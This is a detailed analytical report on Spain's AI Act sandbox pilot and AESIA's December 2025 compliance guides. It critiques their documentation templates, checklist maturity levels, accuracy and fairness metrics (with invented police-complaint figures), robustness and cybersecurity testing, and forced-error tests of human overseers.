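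The pilot cost about 4.3 million euros, which came from EU funds through Spain's Recovery Plan. That is roughly 360,000 euros per admitted system, though the total presumably includes writing the guides. It excludes the companies' own staff time, which the state did not pay for. The ministry gave the 4.3 million figure in only one of the two Spanish versions of its press release.

The version of the ministry's closing press release that includes the cost attributes the 44 applications to 18 small and medium-sized companies, six start-ups and one French company. This cannot be right, because the applicants included Banco Sabadell, a large bank, and Galicia's public health service. In April 2025 the ministry had given almost the same numbers for the firms expected at the first meeting, including partners of the main providers. It seems to have confused those firms with the applicants.

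In these announcements, the ministry quoted its minister and its secretary of state but no one from a company that had gone through the programme. So the public record contains no independent view of whether the diagnosis was accurate, the advice useful or the paperwork manageable. AESIA wrote in its guide that the material was helping the companies prepare for the law and improve their internal quality and safety systems, but gave no evidence.

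### The government's case and its critics

González Veracruz argued at the closing event that the pilot had shown it was possible to innovate while regulating, and that regulation can make companies more competitive because it creates trust. The government also expected the guides to help firms until European standards were ready, and wanted the experience to influence those standards. Taking part in the pilot also let AESIA, the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency see how the requirements applied to real products before they had to enforce them.

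This last benefit is the most plausible. Ponce Solé, a law professor at the University of Barcelona, examined Spanish sandboxes in several sectors, including AI, in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* (2026). The paper observes that technical knowledge in fields such as AI has moved from the state to private companies, and that a sandbox lets officials learn about it in ways that would otherwise be difficult.

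Ponce Solé also sees a danger of regulatory capture in the same exchange. Regulators rely on companies for information and often cannot pay enough to recruit and keep their own specialists, so they may end up defending the interests of the companies they are supposed to supervise. He warns of distorted competition and a lack of transparency as well, and calls for clearer governance and stronger safeguards.

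Spain's sandbox carried a risk of regulatory capture because SEDIA wanted the country's AI companies to grow, advised 12 of them, and helped judge their documents. The involvement of AESIA and the other authorities reduced this risk somewhat. But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials were lenient with a participant, and there is no published evidence either way.

Participants in the sandbox received a diagnosis of their own product, months of consultancy and a diploma. Other companies received none of these, though they can read the general advice in the resulting guides. According to the decree, the sandbox gave participants no competitive advantage because everyone would be able to use the guides, but this is only partly convincing. Ponce Solé notes that proof of having passed a sandbox's tests can help a firm find investors.

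Ponce Solé distinguishes sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product or service within a controlled legal framework, sometimes with exemptions from existing laws, from experimental regulation, which is a test of the rule itself. The Spanish pilot had elements of both, since the companies adapted their products and the government also wanted to learn whether the requirements were workable. He describes how French courts came to accept experiments with rules only under certain conditions. One was an evaluation, planned in advance, that would lead to a decision on whether to keep, change, extend or abandon the rule. Spain could not have changed an EU regulation by itself, but it could have published an evaluation for the Commission and other member states to use. A results report with data would have come close to that.

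CECU, a Spanish federation of consumer organisations, criticised the draft decree, pointing out that civil society groups had repeatedly asked to take part in projects of this kind (CECU, 2023). The scheme centred on providers and the organisations that use their systems. SEDIA could choose experts with a background in associations, but the official descriptions of the expert group do not mention consumers or people affected by the systems.

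This gap could matter in practice because an applicant whom InfoJobs ranks near the bottom, or a borrower whom Dedomena's system rates as a poor risk, may notice harms that neither the provider nor its business customers would think to test for.

### New sandboxes under the 2026 bill

The decree was written to lapse once the AI Act took effect in Spain. On 26 May 2026, shortly before the pilot closed, the government approved a bill on AI that contains rules for later sandboxes. According to LexBlog, AESIA would run the national sandbox that the Act requires. This would move responsibility for the sandbox from SEDIA, the ministry department that promotes the industry, to the supervisor.

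The ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) summarises the conditions under which other authorities could open more sandboxes. Only market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities (which designate and oversee notified bodies) could create them, and each sandbox would have to stay within its authority's sector. A financial supervisor could therefore run one for credit scoring but not for medical software.

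The bill would also require the authorities that make policy in the sectors concerned and those that protect fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox. That partly addresses CECU's concern, since a rights authority might raise questions that providers would rather avoid. The bill would not give consumer organisations themselves a place.

Parliament was still considering the bill when the deadline for amendments passed on 30 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*. AESIA has announced that it will invite new applications under the law, and the AI Act gives Spain until 2 August 2027 to have a working sandbox.

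## The Spanish guides of December 2025: documents, checklist and compliance evidence

The 16 guides are the part of Spain's pilot that companies outside it can use. According to AESIA (2025), SEDIA revised its drafts of the guides with help from the participants, technical advisers, the expert group and several authorities that may have to enforce the AI Act. SEDIA decided to publish them after seeing them help the participating companies prepare for the law, and expected small firms and start-ups to benefit most.

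The guides are only advice, so a company that follows them gains no presumption of conformity. They carry a revision date of 10 December 2025, seven months before the Digital Omnibus changed the Act, so parts of them no longer match the law. For example, the guide on conformity assessment uses an intelligent robot to explain how the Act applies to machinery, which the Omnibus has since moved to a separate law.

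### Three groups of guides and five sample systems

AESIA's download page, *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the guides in three groups. Guides 1 and 2 introduce the law. Guides 3 to 15 cover individual duties: conformity assessment (3), quality management (4), the requirements that call for most of the testing (5 to 11), records (12), post-market monitoring (13), serious incidents (14) and technical documentation (15). Guide 16 is the manual for 12 Excel checklists, one for each requirement from quality management to incidents.

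Five hypothetical systems serve as examples throughout the set:

| Sample system | What it does | Who would use it | Why it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at work | Recognises employees through cameras at entrances and exits and records their hours | Employers | Annex III, biometrics |
| Promotion | Assesses whether an employee should move to a new post, and influences the pay | Employers | Annex III, employment |
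| Public aid | Predicts a family's risk of social exclusion, then decides whether it receives aid and how much | Public administrations | Annex III, essential services |
| Insulin pump | Monitors a patient, delivers insulin automatically and sends alarms | Hospitals | Annex I, medical devices |
| False reports | Estimates how likely it is that a complaint to the police is false | Police forces | Annex III, law enforcement |

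The examples show how a conscientious provider might fill in its documents. None of them is one of the 12 pilot systems, and they cannot show where a real provider got stuck.

### The technical file

Most of the written evidence goes into the technical documentation. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025), guide 15, divides the contents required by Annex IV of the Act into 12 sections and lists what the provider should write in each. The sections start with the system's purpose, its versions and the hardware it runs on, then cover the training data, design choices, tests, human oversight and risk management, and end with the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

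The provider can choose what form the file takes. One sample company keeps its file in a wiki, and another uses folders with a master document that lists where each item is and which part of the Act it relates to. The provider must keep the file for ten years, so the company with the wiki also deposits the access details for its backup with a notary.

AESIA is most specific about tests. For each test, the provider records the date, the data and system versions, and the results, and the people responsible sign. The provider also states the minimum acceptable values for accuracy and robustness. If it cannot guarantee them, it explains how it will notify people that the system may be interrupted or shut down. These demands are useful because they commit the provider to values that someone can later compare with the system's performance, although the provider chooses those values itself.

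Elsewhere the guide asks for more than the law does. Annex IV requires the provider's name, and under that heading AESIA also asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who built the system. AESIA probably took this from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation, since AESIA's table of references links the standard's section on human resources to the same item. A company that left this out would not be breaking Annex IV, though an inspector might well want to know who built the system.

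The guides also fill a gap that harmonised standards were meant to fill. If a provider has not applied such standards, Annex IV requires a detailed description of the solutions it used instead. AESIA told the pilot's participants to describe the measures from the guides in that part of the file. It also wrote that a provider "must follow the sandbox guides" to determine what to document, although it describes the text containing this instruction as non-binding.

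AESIA lists topics under almost every item but rarely says how much detail is enough. For small firms, the agency considers it proportionate to cover the Annex IV sections and give each task to the person who knows the subject.

### Logs

The Act requires automatic logs for three purposes: to spot situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, to support monitoring after sale, and to let the deployer follow how the system is working. Under AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), guide 12, the provider decides whether each measure in its risk plan needs a log as evidence. For every log, it then defines the need, objectives, scope, fields and person responsible. Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

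For the insulin pump, AESIA suggests recording the time and size of each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, and any alarms. A doctor or inspector could learn a lot from this log about how the pump behaves.

The log for the attendance system is less convincing. Its stated aim is to prevent discrimination, and one possible objective is that the system should be equally accurate for all employees. AESIA's suggested fields include the time, the image of the face, the result, the level of confidence and any errors detected, but not sex or ethnic origin. The log alone would therefore not show whether the cameras fail more often for one group than for another. The employer may hold some data on sex or ethnic origin elsewhere, and collecting it raises data protection problems, as NAV found in Norway.

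AESIA sets a low minimum for logging documentation. It says two items in the technical file "could be considered sufficient": the test procedures with their logs and signed reports, and the description of the monitoring system. As good practice, it recommends that the provider also explain why it chose each log, where it stores the records, who can open them and when it deletes them. A company could therefore meet the minimum without explaining why its logs capture the right events.

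### Quality management, monitoring and incidents

Guide 4 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The provider has to document each of the article's 13 parts and check that none is missing. A small firm can use simpler procedures, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

The main document for post-market monitoring is a plan. In its summary of guide 13, Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance* describes a monitoring system as a set of processes and tools that collect data from an AI system and turn them into indicators of how it is operating. For instance, the provider of the public aid system might track how many refusals officials reverse on appeal. AESIA expects the plan to cover the risks the provider has already identified and explain how the provider will monitor each one. It also warned companies to look out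 for a Commission template, which under the original Act would have set out what every plan must contain. The Omnibus has since made the template voluntary.

Guide 14 explains how to report serious incidents to the authorities. It is 25 pages long by the law firm Alston & Bird's count, while the guide on technical documentation is 62. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. AESIA's example is an insulin pump that gives a wrong dose and causes death or serious harm.

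The public aid system is a harder case. If it wrongly refuses a family, the provider has to work out whether the refusal was an ordinary error or a breach of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. One refusal is often not enough to tell, because discrimination tends to show up only when someone compares many decisions.

### Passing the conformity assessment

AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025), guide 3, explains how a provider brings these documents together before it sells a system. Under internal control, which applies to the public aid system, the provider makes three checks:

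1. It confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It uses the technical file to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, if necessary by running trials or tests, and documents how it did so.
3. It confirms that the way it designed the system, and the way it will monitor it, match what the file says.

Once the provider has done all three, AESIA considers the assessment "carried out and passed". The guide doesn't explain what to do if a check finds a problem. The law does not allow the provider to sell a system that fails the requirements, but a company that used this part of the guide as a to-do list could mistake finishing the checks for passing them.

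A notified body has more ways of finding out whether the file is accurate. It can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and demand more evidence or further tests. It must carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. It also periodically audits the provider's quality management system and can visit the places where the provider develops and tests its AI.

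These checks take time. AESIA reports that medical device assessments in Spain have averaged about six to 12 months and have recently reached 18 months. No notified body for the AI Act existed when AESIA published the guide.

### How the checklist turns an article into a work plan

AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025), guide 16, describes the tool participants used to find out where their systems fell short. The tool consists of 12 Excel files, each with the same nine tabs. Five tabs contain information, and the company fills in the other four.

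Each file begins with an article of the Act, such as Article 13 on transparency, split into its paragraphs with a short summary of each. The next tab lists "guiding measures", which are practical steps towards meeting the article. SEDIA took them from good practice in the software industry. It expected them to be more detailed than the European standards because it thought the standards would describe what a company must achieve and the guides how to achieve it. Each measure comes with questions that help the company judge whether it already has the measure in place. Another tab shows which measures help with which paragraphs.

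The company then assesses itself. The file contains one row for every pairing of a measure with a paragraph, so a measure that serves three paragraphs appears three times. In each row, the company chooses how difficult the measure would be to apply (high, medium or low) and how far it has got. AESIA calls the second answer the maturity level. Seven of the eight levels combine the state of the paperwork with the state of the work:

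| | Not implemented | Being implemented | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not documented | L1 | no level | L6 |
| Being documented | L2 | no level | L7 |
| Documented | L3 | L4 | L5 |

The eighth level, L8, means that the company considers the measure unnecessary for its system.

When the company picks a level, Excel marks the row as diagnosed and enters a value for the adaptation plan. A company at L3 has written a procedure but not yet put it into practice, while one at L6 already does the work but hasn't documented it. The company then adds deadlines and effort estimates to turn these entries into its plan.

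A company can also propose its own measures. It describes each one in a separate document, marks the paragraphs the measure applies to and assesses it in the same way. In the pilot, SEDIA reviewed these proposals and was to consult outside experts and organisations before rejecting one. This is sensible, because a company may have found a better way to meet a requirement than the one in the guides.

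None of the levels covers a company that is still working on both a measure and its documentation, which must be common. The levels are also not numbered in order of completeness, since L5 is the most complete state and L6 and L7 are less so.

More seriously, no level records whether a measure works. If the provider of the promotion system adopts a measure to compare its results for women and men, it can enter L5 once it has described the comparison and carried it out, even if the results differ greatly. L8 is also easy to misuse. The company has to fill in only the two answers in each row, so it can call a measure unnecessary without giving a reason there. The manual provides for official review of the company's own measures but not of its L5 and L8 entries. Officials in the pilot could question those entries later, when they analysed the documents, but nobody does this for a company that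 downloads the files today.

### One requirement, followed through the public aid system

The public aid system decides by itself whether a family receives help and how much, whereas NAV's model in Norway was at first meant only to advise an official. The aid system can refuse a family that qualifies (a false negative) or pay one that does not (a false positive). If the provider makes the system more generous, false negatives will usually fall and false positives will rise.

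Article 11 of the Act requires a technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV, including a description of any trade-off the provider made in choosing technical solutions to meet the requirements. AESIA illustrates this with the aid system. The provider's risk analysis identifies the harm to a family refused by mistake, so the provider accepts slightly more false positives to avoid such refusals.

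In the checklist for technical documentation, a row for this duty would pair the relevant paragraph of Article 11 with a measure such as documenting trade-offs. The guiding question might be whether the file explains what the provider gave up and why. A provider that has adjusted the system but written nothing would choose L6, and its adaptation plan would have to include writing the explanation.

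To satisfy the item, the provider writes a short note explaining which requirements the trade-off involves, why it was necessary, how it changes the way the system works, how the provider implemented the change technically, and its consequences for the system's purpose. Suppose the test data include 1,000 families that qualify for aid. The provider might write that the first version refused 60 of them and the adjusted version refuses 30, but that the number of families accepted by mistake rises from 50 to 80. A signed and dated test report would support these figures.

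A supervisor could verify quite a lot from these papers, starting with whether the note covers the five points. The harm described in the note should also appear in the risk analysis. The test report should name the version of the system in use, be dated before the system went into service, and give the same figures as the note.

The supervisor could not tell from the same papers whether the provider ran the test as described, because a signature makes someone responsible for the result without confirming it. The supervisor also could not tell whether 30 wrongful refusals in 1,000 is acceptable, because neither the Act nor the guide sets a limit.

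The test data pose a deeper problem because they may repeat officials' past mistakes. AESIA describes the system's training data as stored records of earlier cases, whether or not officials granted the aid, and says that the test data should be of exactly the same nature. So "qualifies" may in practice mean that an official once granted the aid. If officials wrongly refused families without a fixed address, the same refusals by the system would count as correct, and the error rate would look better than it is. To discover this, someone would have to carefully reassess a sample of refused applications. The provider could do that and put the results in the file, but nothing in the five points would prompt it to.

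The supervisor could learn more by testing the system. AESIA gives an example of a foreseeable but unwanted result, in which the system refuses aid to a family because the family's details are incomplete or unlike anything in the training data. An inspector could submit such applications and see whether the system rejects them or passes them to an official. That would require access to the system and staff who know how to design the test. Because the aid system falls under internal control, no outside assessor has to run such a test before a public administration starts using it.

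### Three kinds of evidence

A written procedure for testing the aid system shows that a process exists. A signed and dated report, or a log of an official's review, is evidence that someone followed the process. To show that the system behaves well, the provider needs results, such as error rates on suitable data, a comparison between groups of families, or the share of refusals upheld on appeal.

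In the Spanish templates, providers mostly give evidence that a process exists. This is true of nearly everything about quality management, the monitoring plan and most of the technical file, which consists largely of descriptions. Providers show that they followed their processes mainly through signed test reports, records of changes and logs. They must also document the system's behaviour by stating in the technical file how accurate it is, including for the particular groups it will be used on, and by reporting possible discriminatory effects. AESIA leaves them to choose the measures and acceptable values for this, with help from the guides on accuracy and robustness.

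Much of this comes from the Act. Annex IV requires descriptions, and SEDIA could not have turned it into a list of performance limits. A template also has to suit both an insulin pump and a system that ranks employees. A question about whether a procedure exists makes sense for both, but the same limit on errors would not.

Evidence about processes is also useful. If a family complains about a refusal two years later, an investigator will need to know which version of the system made the decision, what data it used and who was responsible. Without the file and the logs, the investigator may have no way to find out. A small company that has never written any of this down would probably gain a lot from working through the checklist.

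A supervisor with little time may mistake a complete file for a sign of a good system. Counting the rows at L5 is much easier than judging whether 1,000 test cases were the right ones. A provider could document and carry out every measure and still sell a system that refuses too many families in need. That provider would look better than a careful one with an accurate system but poor paperwork.

### What the pilot changed in the guides

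The published files show little about what the participants' experience changed. The guides on records and technical documentation and the checklist manual each have a revision date but no list of changes. AESIA writes that the second introductory guide helps clear up some of the most common doubts from the pilot, so the companies' questions presumably influenced its definitions and examples. The pilot probably also influenced the checklist, which lets companies add their own measures because, AESIA explains, experience had shown that some already used equally valid methods.

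Other passages seem to be older than the pilot. The guide on technical documentation has two almost identical paragraphs about providing a diagram that shows which components count as AI. One refers to Article 3, which defines AI systems in the final Act, and the other to Annex I, where the Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI techniques. The guide also repeatedly places the product-safety laws in Annex II, as the proposal did, although the final Act lists them in Annex I.

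The guides also contain simpler slips. One example mentions 11 sections, but the guide has 12. Another has the promotion system's heading but lists national, regional and local government as the users, which fits the aid system better. The checklist manual still has a confidentiality notice, although anyone can download it.

These errors don't make the advice wrong, but they suggest that SEDIA updated parts of existing drafts rather than rewriting them after watching 12 companies use them. The guide on technical documentation, for example, still tells participants what to do if European standards do not appear while the sandbox is running.

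SEDIA's decisions on the measures companies proposed would be better evidence of what it learned. AESIA described an approved proposal as a success for the company, because others in Spain and Europe could apply the new measure. But the manual does not identify any measure that came from a participant, so readers cannot tell which parts of the checklist reflect what companies do and which SEDIA wrote before the pilot began.

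## The Spanish guides of December 2025: methods for testing AI systems

The seven guides that deal most with testing cover risk management (guide 5), human oversight (6), data (7), transparency (8), accuracy (9), robustness (10) and cybersecurity (11). The guides on accuracy, robustness and oversight let the provider choose the measures and the minimum scores, but the provider has to justify both by the system's purpose and its risks to people. The guides' value therefore depends on whether they would lead a conscientious provider to a test that reveals its system's faults.

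### From a risk to a measurement

Testing starts from the provider's list of risks. AESIA's *Guía de gestión de riesgos*, guide 5, explains how to identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce them, and includes an Excel file with worked examples for several systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar approach in its *AI Risks Management Guidance* (2025), which covers risks to principles such as fairness, accuracy and security. Institutions have to demonstrate how they identified and reduced these risks.

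One of the Spanish sample systems estimates how likely it is that a complaint to the police is false. Its most serious error is to label a genuine complaint as false, because the police may then not treat the complainant properly. The provider needs a measure that reflects this risk. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* (2025), guide 9, lists dozens of measures, grouped by type of model. For a system that predicts a quantity, the provider might use the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and true values. For a system that sorts cases into two categories, the provider starts with a confusion matrix, a table of the system's right and wrong answers in each category.

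The provider records its choice in a model card, a short standard description of the model. In AESIA's template, the provider explains why it chose its metrics and decision thresholds, how it calculated the values and how uncertain they are.

The rules on test data are sound, and a provider that breaks them can badly overestimate its system:

- The test data represent the use for which the provider intends the system.
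- No example from the training data appears in the test data.
- The provider does not use the test data to adjust the model's settings.
- When it compares two models, it prepares the data in the same way and tests both on the same set.

AESIA applies these rules less carefully in its own example. The provider of the complaints system collects complaints from across Spain, apparently in equal numbers from each territory. A small province then counts for as much as Madrid, and the overall error rate will differ from the one the police would see unless the provider weights the results. To keep training and test data apart, the provider gives each complaint an identifier calculated from its text. This catches exact copies but would miss a complaint refiled with one word changed. The provider also mixes the complaints at random, so the test cannot show how well the system would perform on next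 year's complaints.

AESIA measures the employee promotion system's rankings with discounted cumulative gain. The provider divides each candidate's relevance score by log(k + 1), where k is the candidate's position in the list, and adds up the results, so a good candidate contributes more near the top than near the bottom. The total also rises with the number of candidates, so a provider cannot compare a firm of ten people with one of a hundred unless it divides each firm's total by the best total possible for that firm, a step the guide omits. Someone also has to decide how relevant each employee is, and scores taken from managers' past decisions would have the same flaw as the aid system's old case records.

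### A thousand complaints to the police

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the police test the complaints system on 1,000 complaints, of which 30 are false and 970 genuine. The system flags 27 of the false complaints and misses three. It also flags 97 genuine complaints and passes the other 873.

The system is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, an accuracy of 90 per cent. But only 27 of the 124 complaints it flagged, or 22 per cent, are false. A system that never flagged anything would be useless to the police but would still be 97 per cent accurate, because 970 of the complaints are genuine. In the table, TP (true positives) stands for the 27 false complaints flagged, FN (false negatives) for the three missed, FP (false positives) for the 97 genuine complaints flagged and TN (true negatives) for the 873 passed.

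| Measure | Formula | This system | A system that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 90% | 97% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 22% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.41 | undefined |
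| Lift | precision / share of false complaints | 7.3 | undefined |

Providers can use Guide 9 to notice the problem. AESIA expects providers of two-category systems to report the confusion matrix, which directly shows the 97 wrongly flagged people, and the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as the system catches more of the false complaints. AESIA also recommends comparing the system with a trivial one that always gives the most common answer, which here would reveal the 97 per cent.

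Other measures on the lists would hide the fact that 78 per cent of the people flagged told the truth. Balanced accuracy is low for the system that flags nothing, but it is 90 per cent for the real one. A lift of 7.3 means that a flagged complaint is about seven times as likely to be false as an average one, which might impress a buyer.

For this sample system, AESIA picks the area under the ROC curve, one of the measures that make the system look good. The curve plots recall against the share of genuine complaints wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for one that flags at random. The area calculated from this one result is 0.90. It would also be 0.90 if half of all complaints were false, although 90 per cent of the flags would then be right and the situation would be very different for the people involved.

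AESIA's own advice elsewhere contradicts this choice. An annex to guide 9 recommends the precision-recall curve when one category is rare, and AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025), guide 10, also warns against relying on the ROC area in such cases. However, the provider in the example adds a confusion matrix to its model card, so a careful reader could still find the 97. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, from the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, gives a simpler example of the problem. If 90 per cent of emails are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90 per cent accurate but lets no genuine email through.

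The English translation makes matters worse because it often uses "accuracy" where the correct term is "precision". For instance, it says providers should report an "accuracy and recall curve", which should be a precision and recall curve. Someone working from the translation could calculate an accuracy of 90 per cent when the figure needed is a precision of 22 per cent.

Thirty false complaints is also a very small sample. With 27 of the 30 caught, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74 and 97 per cent. AESIA's model card has a place for providers to explain how they estimated this uncertainty, with confidence intervals as a suggested method.

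Whether 97 wrongly flagged people are too many depends partly on what the police do with a flag, and the guides do not settle the question. An officer who rereads the complaint does much less harm than one who closes the case. The provider could also raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter version caught only 18 false complaints but wrongly flagged just 12 genuine ones, so that 60 per cent of its flags were right. AESIA recommends that digital model cards include a slider showing the results at different thresholds. This is a good idea, because the police could see the trade-off before choosing a threshold.

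### Which groups to compare

The technical file must contain accuracy figures by group. AESIA mentions groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation, and also wants providers to look at combinations, since a system may work for women in general but fail for women from a minority. It lists several definitions of fairness. Statistical parity means the system flags the same share of each group. Predictive equality means it wrongly flags the same share of the cases it should not flag in each group. Equalised odds also requires equal recall. Predictive parity means its flags are correct equally often in each group. AESIA acknowledges that a system cannot always satisfy all these definitions, and asks the provider to document the conflict.

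For the complaints system, the provider chooses predictive parity and "accuracy equity", meaning that the system separates false from genuine complaints equally well in each group. AESIA takes both measures from a 2016 paper about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The company that sold COMPAS wrote the paper in response to the news organisation ProPublica, which had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating.

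The same thing could happen in Spain. Split the invented complaints into two groups:

| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine complaints | 100 | 870 |
| Genuine complaints wrongly flagged | 20 | 77 |
| False complaints | 7 | 23 |
| False complaints caught | 7 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 26% | 21% |
| ROC area, from this one result | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Share of genuine complaints wrongly flagged | 20% | 9% |

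The system treats the groups almost equally by the two chosen measures, but a person from the minority who tells the truth is more than twice as likely to come under suspicion than one from the majority. Predictive equality, which is on AESIA's list, would show this difference. It would have been the better choice for this system because it matches the risk that the provider identified at the start.

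Another suggested measure, the average odds difference, needs more care than AESIA suggests, because it can be zero even when a system works worse for one group. It averages two gaps between groups, one in the share of genuine cases wrongly flagged and the other in recall, and these gaps can cancel out. If the system flagged one group's genuine complaints 10 points more often and caught its false ones 10 points less often, it would work worse for that group on both counts. The result would still be zero, which the glossary says means both groups benefit equally.

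To make any of these comparisons, the provider has to know which group each person belongs to. In the example, the developers receive only anonymised complaints, and guide 9 does not specify how they would check that minority membership makes no difference. A provider in this position would have to start with the section on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in guide 7, AESIA's *Guía de datos y gobernanza de datos*.

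The guides don't specify how large a difference is acceptable. Neither does the Act, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). A Spanish agency could hardly have set one figure for the whole EU, but it could have worked through an example in which a provider finds a gap like this one and has to decide whether to sell the system.

### Changing the input

AESIA sets out a six-step method for testing how a system copes with errors and small changes in its input. The provider sets its requirements and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough.

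The last step has a weakness. If the result is not good enough, the provider goes back to an earlier stage and tries again "until the established robustness goal is reached". AESIA's options include improving the system, but also rethinking the experiments, changing how the provider collects data and correcting the analysis. There are honest reasons to do each of these, but a provider under pressure could also use them to find an easier test. In AESIA's example, the provider of the promotion system records every experiment alongside the model versions, which would at least let an inspector count the attempts. Requiring fresh data for the final test would have been a stronger protection.

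For the complaints system, AESIA describes one of the few experiments in the guides. The provider worries that single words might lead the system to classify a complaint as false, so it takes equal numbers of false and genuine complaints, replaces 5 per cent of the words in each at random with words from a general Spanish list, and checks how the system's answers change.

Any small company could afford to run the test, but AESIA sets no limit on how many answers may change. Random replacement is also a crude way to imitate real variation. It changes ten words in a complaint of 200, and if one of them is "not" or "knife", a different answer may be correct. Spelling mistakes, paraphrases or the same events told by someone with poor Spanish would be closer to what a police station receives. The provider could also change only the name or the neighbourhood to test for discrimination. The equal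 mix of true and false complaints suits this experiment, but the provider should not calculate precision from it, because the system in the worked example would appear to be right in 90 per cent of its flags.

AESIA's additional check on this system is harder to defend. The provider takes a control group of complaints, counts how often certain words appear in the false and the genuine ones, and uses these counts to build a function that gives the correct result for every complaint in the group. It then compares the system's predictions with the function's, for complaints both inside and outside the group. AESIA calls this a formal method, a term for mathematical proof that a system has some property, but the comparison doesn't prove any property of the system. A function that fits the control group perfectly may be useless for other complaints. If the system agrees with the function, it may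 be relying on keywords, which is the fault the provider set out to avoid.

Guide 10 also covers formal methods, which can prove, for instance, that a system will still recognise a car if someone rotates the photograph by five degrees. AESIA gives a good explanation of the main difficulty, which is that only imprecise methods scale to large networks. AESIA's imaginary provider of the promotion system gives up on proof and combines statistics with experiments, as most real companies would have to.

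A system also has to stay robust over time. AESIA distinguishes data drift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, from model drift, in which the probability of each answer for a given input, P(Y|X), changes. An increase in complaints to the police about online fraud would be data drift. Model drift could occur if a new kind of insurance fraud made a familiar story about a stolen phone much more likely to be false.

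When the provider cannot yet know the right answers, AESIA suggests estimating performance from the model's own confidence. This can work for data drift if the confidence figures are reliable, but it will miss model drift, because the model's confidence stays the same. AESIA also has officers correct the system's errors for the provider to use in later training. This is sensible, but it misses the worst cases. If the police drop a genuine complaint because of a flag, they may never find out the flag was wrong.

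AESIA should remove the Hippocratic License and RAIL, a family of licences for responsible AI, from its recommendations on certifying robustness. These licences restrict what people may do with software, but they provide no evidence that the software works.

### Attacks on the system

AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), guide 11, focuses on attacks specific to AI and leaves general IT security to other standards. The provider lists its assets, such as the training data and the trained model, and the people who handle them. It looks for weaknesses in each, introduces controls and periodically reviews whether the controls work.

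The guide covers attacks that poison training data, tamper directly with the model, or use inputs crafted to cause mistakes (evasion). It also covers attempts to recover private training data from the model's answers or to copy the model by querying it. Attackers may also plant harmful code in a component that the provider buys or downloads, overload the system, or learn about it from its power consumption and response times. AESIA stresses that the list is not exhaustive.

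The draft European standard *prEN 18282* covers many of the same attacks, including poisoning, evasion and breaches of confidentiality. A company that has followed guide 11 should therefore be able to reuse much of its work when the standard is published.

AESIA wants providers to be able to show which control they applied to each risk. This shows that they considered the attack, but the periodic review should test whether the control stops it. For the sample system that recognises employees at the door, a company might ask 20 volunteers to try to pass as colleagues using photographs, masks or patterned glasses, and count how many succeed.

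### Testing the people in charge

AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), guide 6, adopts three measures from guide 8, on transparency, to help people understand the system they oversee. The measures are to explain the system from the general to the particular, adapt the language to the reader, and use counterfactuals, which show what would have led to a different result. The public aid system, for example, should give a family the reasons for a refusal and the conditions under which it would have accepted them. A provider could easily test such an explanation by changing the application as described and submitting it again.

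The most original method in the seven guides tests for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. AESIA suggests building a "forced error" mode into the system, which deliberately produces some wrong results so the organisation can see whether its staff notice. In one example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. In another, an aid system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it in training and before the system goes live. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate error in real use could hurt someone.

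Testing overseers with a forced error goes further than the Act, which only requires that they can remain aware of automation bias. The test shows what they do in practice. In Norway, NAV and Datatilsynet had worried that busy advisers would accept every prediction, and a forced error is a practical way to find out whether they do.

The method still needs details that AESIA leaves out, including the number of errors to use and a pass mark. If an official catches 15 errors out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent, so a test with only a handful of errors would show very little. The test should also count how often staff reject correct results, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. People who know they are being tested will probably also check more carefully than they would when tired and facing a backlog.

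Records from real use could supply some of the missing evidence. AESIA wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. If officials confirm 99 per cent of proposals, either the system is very good or nobody is checking it, and the results of the forced errors would help to show which. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that effective safeguards will need more empirical research on how people work with AI. Organisations that ran the forced-error test and published the results would contribute to that research.

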